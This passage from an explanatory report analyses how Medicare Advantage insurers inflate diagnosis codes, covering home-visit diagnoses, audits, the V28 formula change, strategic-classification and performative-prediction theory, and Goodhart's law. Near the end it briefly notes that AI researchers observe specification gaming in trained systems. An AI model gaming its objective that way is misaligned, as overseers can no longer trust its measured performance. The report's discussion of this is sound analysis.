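Doing one task could also make the other easier. For example, a nurse who examines a member to look for codes might find a condition that needs treatment. When the tasks are related this way, the last term of the cost is −0.5ab, and care equals (4 + 2w)/3. If neither task affects the other, the term disappears and care stays at 1.

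| Payment for coding | Care if the tasks compete | Care if they are unrelated | Care if they help each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 2.33 |

The best payment for coding therefore depends on how coding and care interact. Let K be the value to Medicare of a unit of coding, and V the value of a unit of care beyond what the insurer gains from it. Ignoring measurement error, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives a best payment of K − 0.5V if the two tasks compete and K + 0.5V if they help each other. If K were zero, Medicare would do best to penalise coding that crowds out care and pay for coding that leads to it.

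Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. Insurers do something similar when they hire a separate company to visit members at home. These visits take little of the family doctor's time, so they are unlikely to displace care. But they can improve care only if someone acts on what the visitor finds.

### Diagnoses with no treatment on record

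The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) looked for signs of such action in *Medicare Advantage* (2024). It found 1.7 million people with a diagnosis that raised payment but appeared in their 2022 records only on a health risk assessment or a chart review linked to one, and on no other record of a visit, test, procedure or medical supply. These diagnoses brought insurers an estimated $7.5 billion in 2023, or about $4,400 per person. MedPAC's estimate for health risk assessments is twice as high, probably in part because the inspector general left out people who had more than one assessment or changed contracts during the year.

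A home visit brought in $1,869 on average, compared with $365 for an assessment at a clinic. Vascular disease brought in the most, $967 million, followed by major depression and other serious mental illnesses at $868 million. For 19,028 people, the assessment was the only record of any care in 2022.

HHS OIG says the diagnosis may have been wrong, the patient may not have received the care they needed, or the insurer may not have submitted all its records. The investigators did not check medical records, so they could not tell which was true. Their data also leave out care from the Veterans Health Administration, and probably prescriptions covered by Medicare's separate drug benefit. Somebody taking antidepressants on a repeat prescription might therefore look untreated. The Better Medicare Alliance (2020) complained that an earlier report from the same office drew sweeping conclusions from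 incomplete data.

Missing records could explain the whole pattern only if they were far more common at some insurers than at others, because twenty companies with half of all members received 80 per cent of the money. UnitedHealth received $3.73 billion, about half the total, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Medicare Advantage plans received billions from Medicare for home visits*. The company called the report misleading and said its visits lead to follow-on care for the vast majority of patients it engages with.

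The evidence is clearer for Matrix Medical Network, which carried out home visits for more than 30 insurers. In June 2026 it agreed to pay $36.5 million to settle a fraud lawsuit. Unlike many companies that settle, it admitted a good deal, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, reports in *United States Announces $36.5 Million Settlement Of Medicare Fraud Lawsuit Against Matrix*. Matrix admitted that its nurses gave no treatment and prescribed no drugs. It also admitted that the visits often produced diagnoses that no other provider had reported that year or in the two years before or after. In numerous instances, the nurse's form did not contain enough clinical information to support the diagnosis.

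The government also alleged that Matrix's staff pressed nurses to add "missed" diagnoses and sometimes added them without a nurse's approval. It said patients got no referrals to specialists, only general advice to follow up with their doctors. These claims are not among the listed admissions.

The external auditors of UnitedHealth's HouseCalls visits did not check whether patients later received treatment. Kelly explains in *UHC's HouseCalls Report Shows Medical Record Support but Ignores Central Question* that they compared the codes from 200 visits in 2025 with the notes from those visits. They did not review whether the diagnoses were clinically valid or look at records from the patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth says a team called Care Connectors arranges follow-up for members with new or worsening conditions.

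This evidence best fits the two-task model's column for unrelated tasks. Many diagnoses seem to have led to no treatment, but there is no sign in the inspector general's data that the visits reduced other care.

### Home visits and later health

A home visit could also help in ways that don't show up as treatment for a particular code, for example if a nurse notices loose rugs or an empty fridge. UnitedHealth Group's *Optum HouseCalls study shows fewer ED visits, inpatient hospital care* (2023) reports that members who had a visit used emergency departments and hospitals less. But the company was evaluating its own programme, and people who accept a visit may already take better care of themselves than people who decline one.

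Independent research on home visits is not much more conclusive. *Effects of home visiting programmes on community-dwelling older adults with chronic multimorbidity*, a review of studies of older people with several long-term illnesses, found better quality of life and fewer readmissions and emergency visits. But many programmes combined visits with telephone calls, and the reviewers could not tell which had helped. A programme with regular follow-up is also very different from one yearly assessment, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about visits like Matrix's.

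Medical groups that both record diagnoses and treat patients have a better chance of connecting the coding to the care. APG's *How Physician Groups Achieve Better Health Outcomes for Medicare Advantage Enrollees* (2025), a study summary from a trade association of doctors' groups, compares patients in traditional Medicare with Medicare Advantage patients whose doctors were at "full risk", meaning they bore the cost of the patients' care. The full-risk patients did better on 16 of 20 measures and about the same on the other four. Their doctors gained both from recording diagnoses and from keeping people out of hospital, so the study cannot show which incentive helped.

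Coding can also make care look better than it is. Suppose a group's patients have 10 hospital admissions, exactly as many as their recorded conditions predict. If fuller coding raises the prediction to 12, the group appears to have prevented a sixth of its expected admissions. APG says the researchers adjusted for differences in coding intensity, and the result depends on how well they did this.

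A scheme that CMS ran from 2017 to 2025 shows that better care and higher risk scores can occur together. It let insurers offer extra benefits, lower copayments and rewards for taking part in health activities. According to *The cost of risk score and star rating growth*, the scheme showed promise for improving the quality of care. But risk scores and quality ratings rose more in participating plans than in other plans, and CMS ended the scheme because of its cost, which was over $4 billion in 2021 and 2022.

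### Paying for dementia again

The best evidence that payment can improve care concerns dementia. CMS left dementia out of the formula from 2014 because of doubts about coding accuracy, and restored it in 2020. *Risk Adjustment for Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias in Medicare Advantage* (Fu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used this change to study members' experiences of care.

The researchers had 5,353 responses to a national survey of Medicare Advantage members from 2015 to 2022, including 1,629 from people with dementia. The rest came from people with strokes, paralysis or Parkinson's disease, conditions that were in the payment formula throughout. The researchers compared how the two groups' answers changed after 2020.

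| Outcome | Change for people with dementia, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble getting needed care | −6.6 | −11 to −2 |
| Difficulty with medical bills or dissatisfaction with costs | −9.2 | −16 to −2 |
| Satisfaction with access to specialists | no significant change | −1 to +8 |
| Satisfaction with quality of care | no significant change | −6 to +3 |

People with dementia in traditional Medicare, where the payment formula does not apply, showed no similar change. The pandemic or a general improvement in dementia care is therefore less likely to explain the result.

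The effect on access is surprisingly large, since only 8.7 per cent of the dementia group reported trouble getting care over the whole period. Some of it could come from insurers finding milder cases after 2020, which would reduce the share of the group reporting problems even if nobody's care had improved. Fu and colleagues found no broad change in the make-up of the groups, but they could not see when people were diagnosed. The survey also relies on reports from patients or their relatives, which may differ from the treatment patients received.

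Fu and colleagues cite research showing that dementia diagnoses in Medicare Advantage increased after the payment change. Recorded rates had been notably lower than in traditional Medicare, so some of the increase may have been overdue. *Trends in Incident Dementia Diagnosis Before and After Medicare Risk Adjustment* (Zissimopoulos, Joyce and Jacobson, 2023) notes that the payment gives insurers a reason to find missed cases but also renews concerns about upcoding. Finding real cases matters because a diagnosis helps people get treatment and social services, as *Changes to Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment and Dementia Diagnosis in Older Adults* (Haye, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) points out.

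If the improvement is real, payment and care rose together, as they do in the model when doing one task helps with the other. But care may have improved for another reason. When the formula paid nothing extra for dementia, insurers had an incentive to limit these patients' choice of doctors or require approval for treatment. Paying for the disease weakened that incentive, even for patients already diagnosed. The study therefore supports paying insurers for a costly disease, but it does not show that a more thorough search for codes improves care.

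### Harm from false diagnoses

A false code sent only to CMS wastes money without affecting the patient's treatment. If the diagnosis also enters the patient's medical record, another doctor may act on it. The conditions that Matrix reported without enough evidence included atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Doctors often treat it with blood thinners, which can cause serious bleeding, so a patient who does not have the condition could face that risk without any benefit.

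Audits look for unsupported payments and provide little evidence of how often this kind of harm occurs. In HHS OIG's *CMS Potentially Overpaid Medicare Advantage Organizations $462 Million*, auditors checked a group of stroke codes they considered high-risk. The records did not support the code for any of the 97 people in the sample. From this, the auditors estimated the potential overpayment for 2021 at $462 million. Neither they nor the prosecutors in the Matrix case reported whether the codes had changed anyone's treatment.

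The health economist Paul Jacobs told Kelly that taxpayers and everyone in Medicare help to fund the overpayments, because the overpayments raise the premium for Part B, which covers doctors' visits and outpatient care. People in traditional Medicare pay the higher premium without getting the private plans' extra benefits.

### How much of the money reaches members

Insurers argue that higher payments help patients by funding those benefits. Plans expect to spend most of their rebates, the money they receive for bidding below the benchmark, on members. MedPAC's *Report to the Congress* (2026) gives the average split:

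| Use of the rebate | Share |
|---|---|
| Services that Medicare does not cover, such as dental care | 38% |
| Lower charges when members use care | 26% |
| Better or cheaper drug cover | 19% |
| Administration and profit | 10% |
| Lower Part B premiums | 7% |

Insurers spent roughly $24 billion on the non-Medicare services in 2023. MedPAC says the available data do not show how much members use them, so policymakers cannot easily weigh their value against their cost. Lower charges may do more for health than unused benefits, because some people put off care they cannot afford.

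A higher risk score also raises the main payment, which covers medical care, administration and profit, so the table does not mean that members receive 90 per cent of the extra money from coding. A better test is how benefits change when payments change. In the first two years of V28, insurers cut benefits or raised members' costs by only 17 to 24 per cent of the expected fall in payments, according to an analysis reported by KFF. Earlier research had found that insurers passed on about half of payment changes.

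If members gained from coding at the same rate they lost from V28, the $22 billion that MedPAC attributes to coding in 2026 would give them $3.7 billion to $5.3 billion in benefits. At the older rate of one half, the figure would be $11 billion. These estimates are rough, because insurers may respond differently to a rise in payment than to a cut, and they may absorb a cut for two years before passing on more of it. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) lists the effect of lower payments on benefits among the questions that still need study.

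So far members' losses have been fairly small. KFF describes modest increases in out-of-pocket limits and less money for over-the-counter medicines. The industry has predicted much larger losses. When CMS proposed almost flat payments for 2027, AHIP, the insurers' trade association, cited a forecast that plans trying to keep their premiums at zero under the proposal could halve important benefits such as dental cover. The forecast included the effect of rising medical costs as well as payment policy.

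### V28 and early detection

V28 could also discourage insurers from looking for disease early. It removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes that Adler and colleagues describe as particularly open to strategic coding, and it narrowed the category for vascular disease, the most lucrative condition in the inspector general's report. Some of the people with those codes really were ill, and insurers now have less reason to find others like them.

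Suppose a $40 test finds early vascular disease in one member in ten, so each case costs $400 to find. If the diagnosis code is worth $2,000 to the insurer, it will pay for the test even if nobody treats the disease. If the code is worth nothing, the insurer gains from testing only if early treatment saves it more than $400 per case. It might then stop testing even if the test would improve health, because good treatment does not always save money and patients may change insurers before the savings arrive.

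This is a drawback of removing the code, but the old payment was a poor way to reward early detection because the insurer received the same $2,000 whether or not the patient got treatment.

### Predicting when nursing care should end

Insurers may gain more from refusing expensive care than from giving it, although the two-task model assumes that they gain from giving care. After a hospital stay, some patients go to a skilled nursing facility for a short period of nursing and therapy. Traditional Medicare paid $16,000 on average for a stay in one of these facilities in 2023, according to figures in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*. An insurer that avoided one stay at that price would save about as much as it would earn from eight codes like Mr Smith's. In 2026, 95 per cent of Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require the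 insurer's approval for these stays.

Some companies use software to predict how long a patient will need this care. In a 2023 lawsuit, families of former members allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict, a program from its subsidiary naviHealth, to stop paying while patients still needed care. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and says it is a guide to the help a patient may need.

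Even an accurate prediction would be a bad limit on how many days of care an insurer pays for. Suppose ten patients look the same to the software but need 11, 13, 15 and so on up to 29 days of care. The average is 20 days, so a prediction of 20 is right for the group. If the insurer stopped paying at 20 days, it would cut five of the stays short. The average recorded stay would fall to 17.5 days, and a model trained on the new records would predict that instead.

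The inspector general has found that insurers wrongly refuse some admissions to these facilities. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined the decisions of 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers refused 12 per cent of requests for admission. Patients or their doctors appealed against 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those appealed. NaviHealth handled half of the requests and refused 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent when insurers decided for themselves. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of the NaviHealth refusals that were appealed.

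So about 820 of every 1,000 refusals went unchallenged. Some of these were probably wrong too, but perhaps a smaller share than among the refusals that were appealed, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. The findings do not confirm the allegation about nH Predict, because they concern admission to a facility, whereas the lawsuit is about when care ends, and because the inspector general does not attribute the refusals to an algorithm.

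Less care does not always mean worse health, since some care may be unnecessary. In *Differences in Home Health Services and Outcomes*, Prusynski, D'Alonzo and colleagues (2024) compared about 107,000 Medicare Advantage patients who received nursing and therapy at home with 178,000 similar patients in traditional Medicare. The Medicare Advantage patients had fewer visits over a shorter period. They were more likely to be living in the community when the service ended, but less likely to have improved at moving around and looking after themselves.

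## What happens to the model once payment depends on it

CMS fits its weights to records from traditional Medicare, where doctors have little reason to add diagnosis codes because an extra code earns them little or nothing. It then applies those weights in Medicare Advantage, where a single code can bring an insurer $2,000 a year. A test on past data from traditional Medicare therefore cannot show how the formula will perform in Medicare Advantage. The results for Franklin have the same limitation, since Shenfeld and colleagues trained and tested it on traditional Medicare claims.

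A strategic response is a change someone makes to reported data because a model's output decides a payment. It can weaken the link between codes and costs that the formula relies on. In traditional Medicare, a code for heart failure usually means a doctor dealt with the condition that year. If insurers search old records for every mention of heart failure, the code will also cover milder cases that cost less to treat, but the formula will pay the same amount for them.

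### Planning for a strategic response

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant reads the rule and can change his data before Jury applies it, but each change takes money or effort. Jury wants the decision to be right for Contestant's original data, and Contestant wants to be accepted without spending too much of either.

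Their example is a school that chooses its pupils. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so the number of books at home is a useful predictor. But if the school uses that number to choose pupils, parents can buy books that nobody will read.

Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with more than 50 books. A place is worth $200 to every family, and a book costs $10, so a family will buy up to 19 books to get in. If the school requires 51 books, every family with at least 32 will qualify. If it requires 70, a family with 51 will buy 19 more, but a family with 50 won't buy the 20 it needs, because they would cost as much as the place is worth. The school then admits exactly the pupils it wanted, but families with 51 to 69 books have to buy books they don't need.

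The higher requirement works because every family pays the same price for books. If some families could get books free, all of those families would qualify, no matter how few books they started with.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a good rule when the cost of a change has a simple structure, as it does here. For more general costs, they prove that finding even a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the researchers' estimate of the spammers' costs was partly wrong.

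Keeping the rule secret is not a reliable alternative, because the rule may leak and outsiders can often work it out from the decisions. Secrecy would be particularly hard to maintain in Medicare Advantage, where insurers know both the codes they submit and the payments they receive.

### The best weight when insurers respond

*Strategic Feature Selection* (Kaur, Patil and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to payment formulas, with Medicare Advantage as the main case. Its simplest model has one measure of illness, *x*, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A member's true cost is *x* plus random variation, so the accurate weight on *x* is 1.

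The regulator publishes a weight *t* and pays *t* times the reported value of *x*. An insurer can raise the reported value by an amount *a*, which costs it *a*²/(2*K*). *K* is how easily the insurer can change the measure. Each further increase costs more than the last, as it would if the insurer searched the most promising charts first. The insurer gains *ta* from the increase, so it does best by choosing

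*a* = *Kt*

which raises the payment by *t* × *Kt* = *Kt*². The average squared error, beyond the random variation that no formula can predict, is then

excess error = (*t* − 1)² + (*Kt*²)²

The first term comes from using a weight other than 1, and the second from the inflated reports. For *K* = 1 the results are:

| Weight | Error from the weight | Error from inflated reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
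| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A weight of 1 would be perfect if insurers didn't inflate their reports, but because they do, it is no better than ignoring diagnoses altogether. Halving the weight reduces the overpayment by three quarters, because insurers inflate their reports half as much and earn half as much for each unit of inflation. The best weight is about 0.59.

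The insurer spends *Kt*²/2 on coding, half of what it gains in payment. At a weight of 1, it receives an extra 1 and spends 0.5 of that on finding codes, which doesn't pay for any care.

A lower weight gives insurers a reason to avoid sick people, a serious drawback that the error measure does not capture. At 0.59, an insurer receives only 59 cents for each extra dollar that a sicker member costs. To counter selection, Glazer and McGuire argued for larger differences in payment than an accurate prediction would give. The argument about coding supports smaller differences, so a regulator worried about both problems cannot solve them with the weight alone.

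### Why a flat deduction needs insurers to code alike

A regulator who knows *K* can do better by leaving the weight at 1 and subtracting a fixed sum from every payment. If *K* is 1, insurers inflate each payment by 1, and a deduction of 1 removes the error. Insurers still spend 0.5 per member on coding, because the deduction is the same whatever they report.

Now suppose half of all members belong to an insurer with *K* = 0, which cannot or will not add codes, and half to an insurer with *K* = 2. The average inflation at full weight is still 1, so the same deduction balances the regulator's budget, but the regulator no longer pays either insurer the correct amount.

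| | Insurer with *K* = 0 | Insurer with *K* = 2 | Average excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1, no deduction | correct | overpaid by 2 | 2.00 |
| Weight 1, deduction of 1 | underpaid by 1 | overpaid by 1 | 1.00 |
| Weight 0.59, deduction of 0.35 | underpaid by 0.35 | overpaid by 0.35 | 0.29 |

The deduction removes the average overpayment but leaves the gap between the two insurers at 2. Lowering the weight narrows the gap because the second insurer then gains less from its skill at coding.

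Kaur and colleagues make a similar comparison for a regulator who knows only that *K* is between 0.5 and 2.5. With a weight of 1, the best fixed deduction can leave an excess error of up to 1, while halving the weight with no deduction keeps it to 0.64 or less.

### The 5.9 per cent deduction

Medicare's deduction has the same weakness. The legal minimum rose from 3.41 per cent in 2010 to 5.9 per cent in 2018 and has stayed there, according to Better Medicare Alliance's *Coding Practices and Adjustments in Medicare Advantage* (2022). Because the deduction is a percentage of the score, it also reduces the value of each code, but only slightly. Without it, Mr Smith's morbid obesity code would be worth $2,092 a year instead of $1,968.

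The deduction is right for an insurer whose scores are about 6.3 per cent higher than they would be in traditional Medicare, since 1.063 × 0.941 ≈ 1. Suppose three insurers cover identical people, and the correct payment is $12,000 per person.

| Coding compared with traditional Medicare | Payment after the deduction | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The same | $11,292 | −$708 |
| 6.3% higher | $12,003 | +$3 |
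| 20% higher | $13,550 | +$1,550 |

Real insurers differ at least this much. MedPAC found that in 2024, 16 per cent of members were in plans whose coding was below the level the deduction allows for, while eight insurers coded more than 20 per cent above traditional Medicare. Eight of the ten largest insurers were at least 5 percentage points above the deduction, so most of the industry gained from coding even after CMS corrected for it.

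The Better Medicare Alliance notes that CMS decided the minimum deduction was sufficient for 2023. MedPAC estimates that coding still raised payments by 10 per cent that year. To cancel that increase with a flat deduction, CMS would have had to take about 14.5 per cent off every score, including those of insurers that coded no more than traditional Medicare did.

### Coding intensity since 2016

MedPAC estimates how much coding raises payments after the deduction:

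| Year | Effect on payments |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2% |
| 2018 and 2019 | 4% |
| 2022 and 2023 | 10% |
| 2025 (projected) | 6% |
| 2026 (projected) | 4% |

The rise between 2019 and 2022 came after the deduction reached 5.9 per cent. In *The Game(ing) isn’t Over*, Correa and Patil attribute it to insurers adopting new technology and more effective coding practices. In the worked example, this would be an increase in *K*. A deduction that was right one year would then be too small a few years later, even if all insurers coded alike.

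The fall since 2023 is mainly due to V28. Johnson (2026), in *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*, calculated the 2024 scores of the same members under both versions of the formula. Scores were 18 per cent higher than in traditional Medicare under the old version and 9 per cent higher under V28. CMS used a blend of the two that year, and Johnson estimates that using only the old version would have increased payments to insurers by $10 billion.

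V28 also reduced the differences between insurers. The table groups them by how intensively they coded under the old version.

| Coding above traditional Medicare, old version | Average fall under V28 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5% | 7.9 points |
| 5 to 10% | 5.0 points |
| 10 to 15% | 5.5 points |
| 15 to 20% | 8.5 points |
| 20 to 25% | 11.5 points |
| More than 25% | 23.3 points |

The heaviest coders lost the most, although the pattern is uneven at the lower end and the top group had only 1.5 per cent of members. V28 removed or limited the payment for particular diagnoses, so insurers that had relied on those diagnoses lost more. A larger flat deduction would have cut every insurer's scores by the same percentage.

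These figures probably show V28 at its best. The 2024 scores depend on diagnoses from 2023, the year CMS published the new weights, so insurers had little time to adjust. Johnson warns that coding may change as they adapt. They have ample opportunity, because under V28 Medicare still pays for the codes behind 70 per cent of the coding difference in the ten conditions that had contributed most to it. Correa and Patil report that companies already sell training courses, manuals and AI tools for coding under V28, which shows that insurers are interested in adapting but not how far they will succeed.

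Even if the effect stays at 4 per cent, it will cost more than it used to because Medicare Advantage has grown so much. Correa and Patil put its cost at $7 billion to $10 billion a year in 2018 and 2019, compared with $22 billion in 2026.

### Why CMS staff found a smaller effect

KFF explains that four years of growth in coding, from 2022 to 2026, account for part of the gap between the CMS staff estimate of 1.5 to 2.0 per cent under V28 and MedPAC's 4 per cent. The staff analysis also applied V28 to codes that insurers had collected while the old formula decided their payments, and in 2022 they had no reason to concentrate on the diagnoses that V28 would reward. The result therefore measures how much V28 would have saved if insurers had not responded to it.

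In Johnson's estimate for 2024, scores are 9 per cent above traditional Medicare's, which makes them about 2.6 per cent too high after the deduction. The three estimates under V28 are therefore 1.5 to 2.0 per cent for 2022, 2.6 per cent for 2024 and 4 per cent for 2026, which looks like steady growth of a little over half a percentage point a year. This is only a rough check, because the methods differ and the last figure is a projection that already assumes some growth. If the trend continued, coding would again be raising payments by 10 per cent in about a decade.

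### Retraining on changed data

The usual remedy for a model that has become less accurate is to retrain it on newer data. Shenfeld and colleagues recommend retraining Franklin every year, which would keep it up to date with medical practice and prices. But if CMS continued to train it on traditional Medicare, the training data would never include the codes that insurers add, so retraining could not correct for them.

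CMS could try training on the insurers' own records instead, although MedPAC considers these incomplete. Each new set of weights would then change the codes that insurers report, and those codes would determine the next weights. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this kind of loop. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome or the data. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

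Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, explains that strategic classification starts from what people want, while performative prediction makes assumptions about how smoothly the data change when the model does.

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model. A stable model is the best fit to the data that result from its own use, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest error once people have responded to it. The two can differ because retraining fits a model to the latest data without accounting for how the new model will change them.

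The insurers with *K* = 0 and *K* = 2 show how this can happen. Suppose the regulator starts with a weight of 1, and then fits a new weight and a new flat deduction to the insurers' reports each year. The second insurer's reports are too high by 2*t* and the first's are accurate. A regression on the combined data cannot tell inflation from illness, so it treats reported illness as a less reliable guide to cost. The new weight is

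new *t* = 1 ÷ (1 + *t*²)

The weight falls from 1 to 0.5. Insurers then inflate less, the reports become more reliable, and the next weight is 0.8. The weight then moves to 0.61, then 0.73, and eventually settles at 0.68. There the excess error is 0.32, slightly worse than the 0.29 the regulator could have achieved with a weight of 0.59.

Retraining works fairly well here. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it settles on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the error measure meets certain mathematical conditions. They also show that, under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together.

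When people respond more strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never produce a stable model. Suppose an app forecasts how congested a road will be, from 0 to 1. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, every driver avoids the road and it is empty. If the forecast is lower, they all take it and it is jammed. If the app is retrained each day on the previous day's congestion, its forecasts will alternate between 0 and 1 and be completely wrong every day.

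Retraining can also settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives cases where it settles on the model with the highest error of all. Suppose a lender has two equally large groups of customers, and half of each group would default if the lender treated both groups alike. If the lender predicts a default rate above or below 50 per cent for a group, it changes that group's interest rate, and the actual default rate moves away from 50 per cent in the same direction, 80 per cent as far as the prediction did.

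A lender that predicts default rates of 100 per cent for one group and 0 for the other will see actual rates of 90 and 10 per cent. When it retrains, it will predict 90 and 10, and then see 82 and 18. The predictions keep moving towards 50 per cent for both groups, the stable model, which retraining would not change. Its average squared error is 0.25, compared with 0.10 for the original predictions, and is the highest for any pair of predictions that add up to 100 per cent.

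But the stable model is much fairer to the customers, because the more accurate one achieves its low error by driving almost everyone in one group to default. Neither stability nor accuracy after the response guarantees a good outcome for the people concerned. In the insurance example, the insurer with *K* = 2 still spends 0.47 per member on coding at the stable weight, and the retraining procedure does not count that spending as a loss.

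### Whether a complex model is harder to game

Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that Franklin's design may limit upcoding. Anyone can look up what a diagnosis is worth in CMS's table of weights. In Franklin, a code's effect depends on the member's other codes and can be negative, so an insurer might find it harder to identify the codes that raise its payments. The researchers acknowledge that coding could change if CMS adopted the model, and they did not test how well it would withstand upcoding.

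This complexity would hinder a person with a printed table much more than it would hinder software. For transparency, Shenfeld and colleagues propose that CMS either publish Franklin in full or provide an interface for calculating scores. If a chart review found five uncoded conditions, a program could then calculate the payment for each of the 32 possible combinations and submit the most profitable one. Even if CMS kept the model secret, a large insurer could train a copy of it on its own members' codes and payments, which number in the millions.

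An insurer could also gain by leaving out a correct diagnosis that lowers its payment, which it has no reason to do under CMS's formula. Franklin uses nearly all diagnosis codes, so many minor complaints that don't affect payment now would start to. But if each code changes payment only a little, finding any one of them may not be worth the cost of a search. Which of these effects would be larger is an empirical question.

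Theory gives some reason for caution about richer models. Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, show that a wider choice of models can increase the designer's error, even with unlimited data. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which adding a road to a network makes congestion worse. Their main theorem covers games in which the designer and the other side each respond to what the other is doing. If another outcome would lower the designer's error without making the other side worse off, the designer can, under certain technical conditions, reduce its error by ruling out some of its own models.

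One of their examples concerns people who object to a model's use of certain personal information. Suppose a simple yes-or-no model that avoids this information is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and a fuller model that uses it is wrong 10 per cent of the time on honest data. If people respond to the fuller model by making half of the data random, it will be wrong 50 per cent of the time on that half and 10 per cent on the rest, or 30 per cent overall, so the designer would do better with the simple model.

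Handina and Mazumdar also prove that this cannot happen if the designer commits to a model first and correctly anticipates the response. The richer set includes all the simpler models, so the designer can always choose one of those. CMS does publish its formula first, but it fits the weights as if insurers would not respond. The earlier example shows how much this matters. If every insurer has *K* = 2 and there is no deduction, the excess errors are:

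| How the regulator uses the diagnosis | Weight | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 0 | 1.00 |
| Fits the weight to honest data | 1 | 4.00 |
| Anticipates the response | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Adding the diagnosis quadruples the error if the regulator ignores the response, but cuts it by more than half if the regulator accounts for the response. Kaur and colleagues found something similar when they simulated upcoding with 30 Medicare conditions. Error after upcoding was lowest when the model used 20 of the conditions with reduced weights, and it was almost as low with 25.

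Franklin's training, like that of CMS's formula, does not account for strategic responses, so neither theory nor the published tests support a claim that Franklin resists upcoding. A direct test would give software real medical charts, let it choose among the codes they support, and compare how far it could raise payments under Franklin and under V28.

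## Goodhart's law and specification gaming: how close the comparison is

Diagnosis codes predict costs less reliably once insurers' income depends on them. Economists and management scholars had described this pattern in other fields decades before Medicare began paying by diagnosis, and AI researchers now find something similar in the systems they train.

### The equation that stopped working

Goodhart's law began as a joke about British monetary policy, as the economist Charles Goodhart recounts in *Whither Now?* (1997). Around 1970 the Bank of England asked him whether it could predict how much money people and firms would hold, given their incomes and interest rates. The equation he estimated looked quite stable. The Bank used his work as one argument for ending its direct limits on bank lending, since a stable equation meant it could control the money supply through interest rates alone.

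The new policy began in 1971. Over the next two years broad money, which includes deposits that earn interest, grew far faster than the equation predicted, although interest rates reached 13 per cent in the autumn of 1973. Goodhart thinks much of the growth came from competition between banks, which were now free to bid for large deposits. They offered such good rates that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it.

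The equation for narrow money, which the Bank relied on less, kept working. Goodhart noticed that in most developed countries, the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred measure. He generalised this in 1975 in what he calls a "jocular footnote", which said that when a government relies on an observed statistical regularity to control something, "that regularity will collapse".

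In the broader, popular version of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. This version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) note in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

Risk scores fit Goodhart's original claim well. The statistical regularity here is the link between diagnosis codes and costs in traditional Medicare, and it weakens among private insurers because CMS uses it to pay them.

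### Rewarding the wrong behaviour

Also in 1975, the management scholar Steven Kerr published an essay about organisations that reward behaviour they are trying to discourage. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), includes several examples from medicine and insurance. Mullainathan and Obermeyer later adapted the essay's title for their paper on predicting A while hoping for B.

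A doctor can be wrong by diagnosing a disease that isn't there or by missing one that is. Missing a disease can bring guilt, embarrassment and a lawsuit. A false diagnosis is safer for the doctor, and can bring in extra income and a regular customer. Kerr concludes that doctors have good reason to tolerate many false diagnoses to avoid a few missed diseases.

One of his examples comes from Broward County, Florida, where courts appointed experts to judge whether elderly or disabled people could manage their own affairs. A psychiatrist received $325 for finding someone incapable and $125 for finding the person competent, for the same examination. Of 598 cases completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. This doesn't show how many of the findings were wrong, because relatives may mostly have brought clear cases to court. But the fee had the same flaw as paying a doctor for each diagnosis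 code he confirms, because both pay more for one conclusion than for the other.

Kerr also describes a health insurer that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained when the company paid them too little, but often kept quiet when it paid too much. New employees soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" The company mostly caught errors in one direction, as an insurer does when its chart reviews look for missing codes and ignore unsupported ones.

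He suggests four causes: managers like simple numbers, they reward whatever is easiest to see, they sometimes put fairness ahead of efficiency, and they are sometimes hypocrites who get the behaviour they want while claiming to oppose it. The first two apply readily to risk scores, since a new diagnosis code is much easier to count than an avoided illness.

### Two measured cases in Germany

In 2009, Germany began paying its competing public health insurers partly based on patients' diagnoses. A diagnosis raises the payment only if the doctor marks it as "validated". *Plan responses to diagnosis-based payment* (Bauhoff, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) compared codes that raised payments with similar codes that did not. Between 2008 and 2013, the share of diagnoses that doctors marked as validated rose by 2.6 to 3.6 percentage points more for the codes that raised payments.

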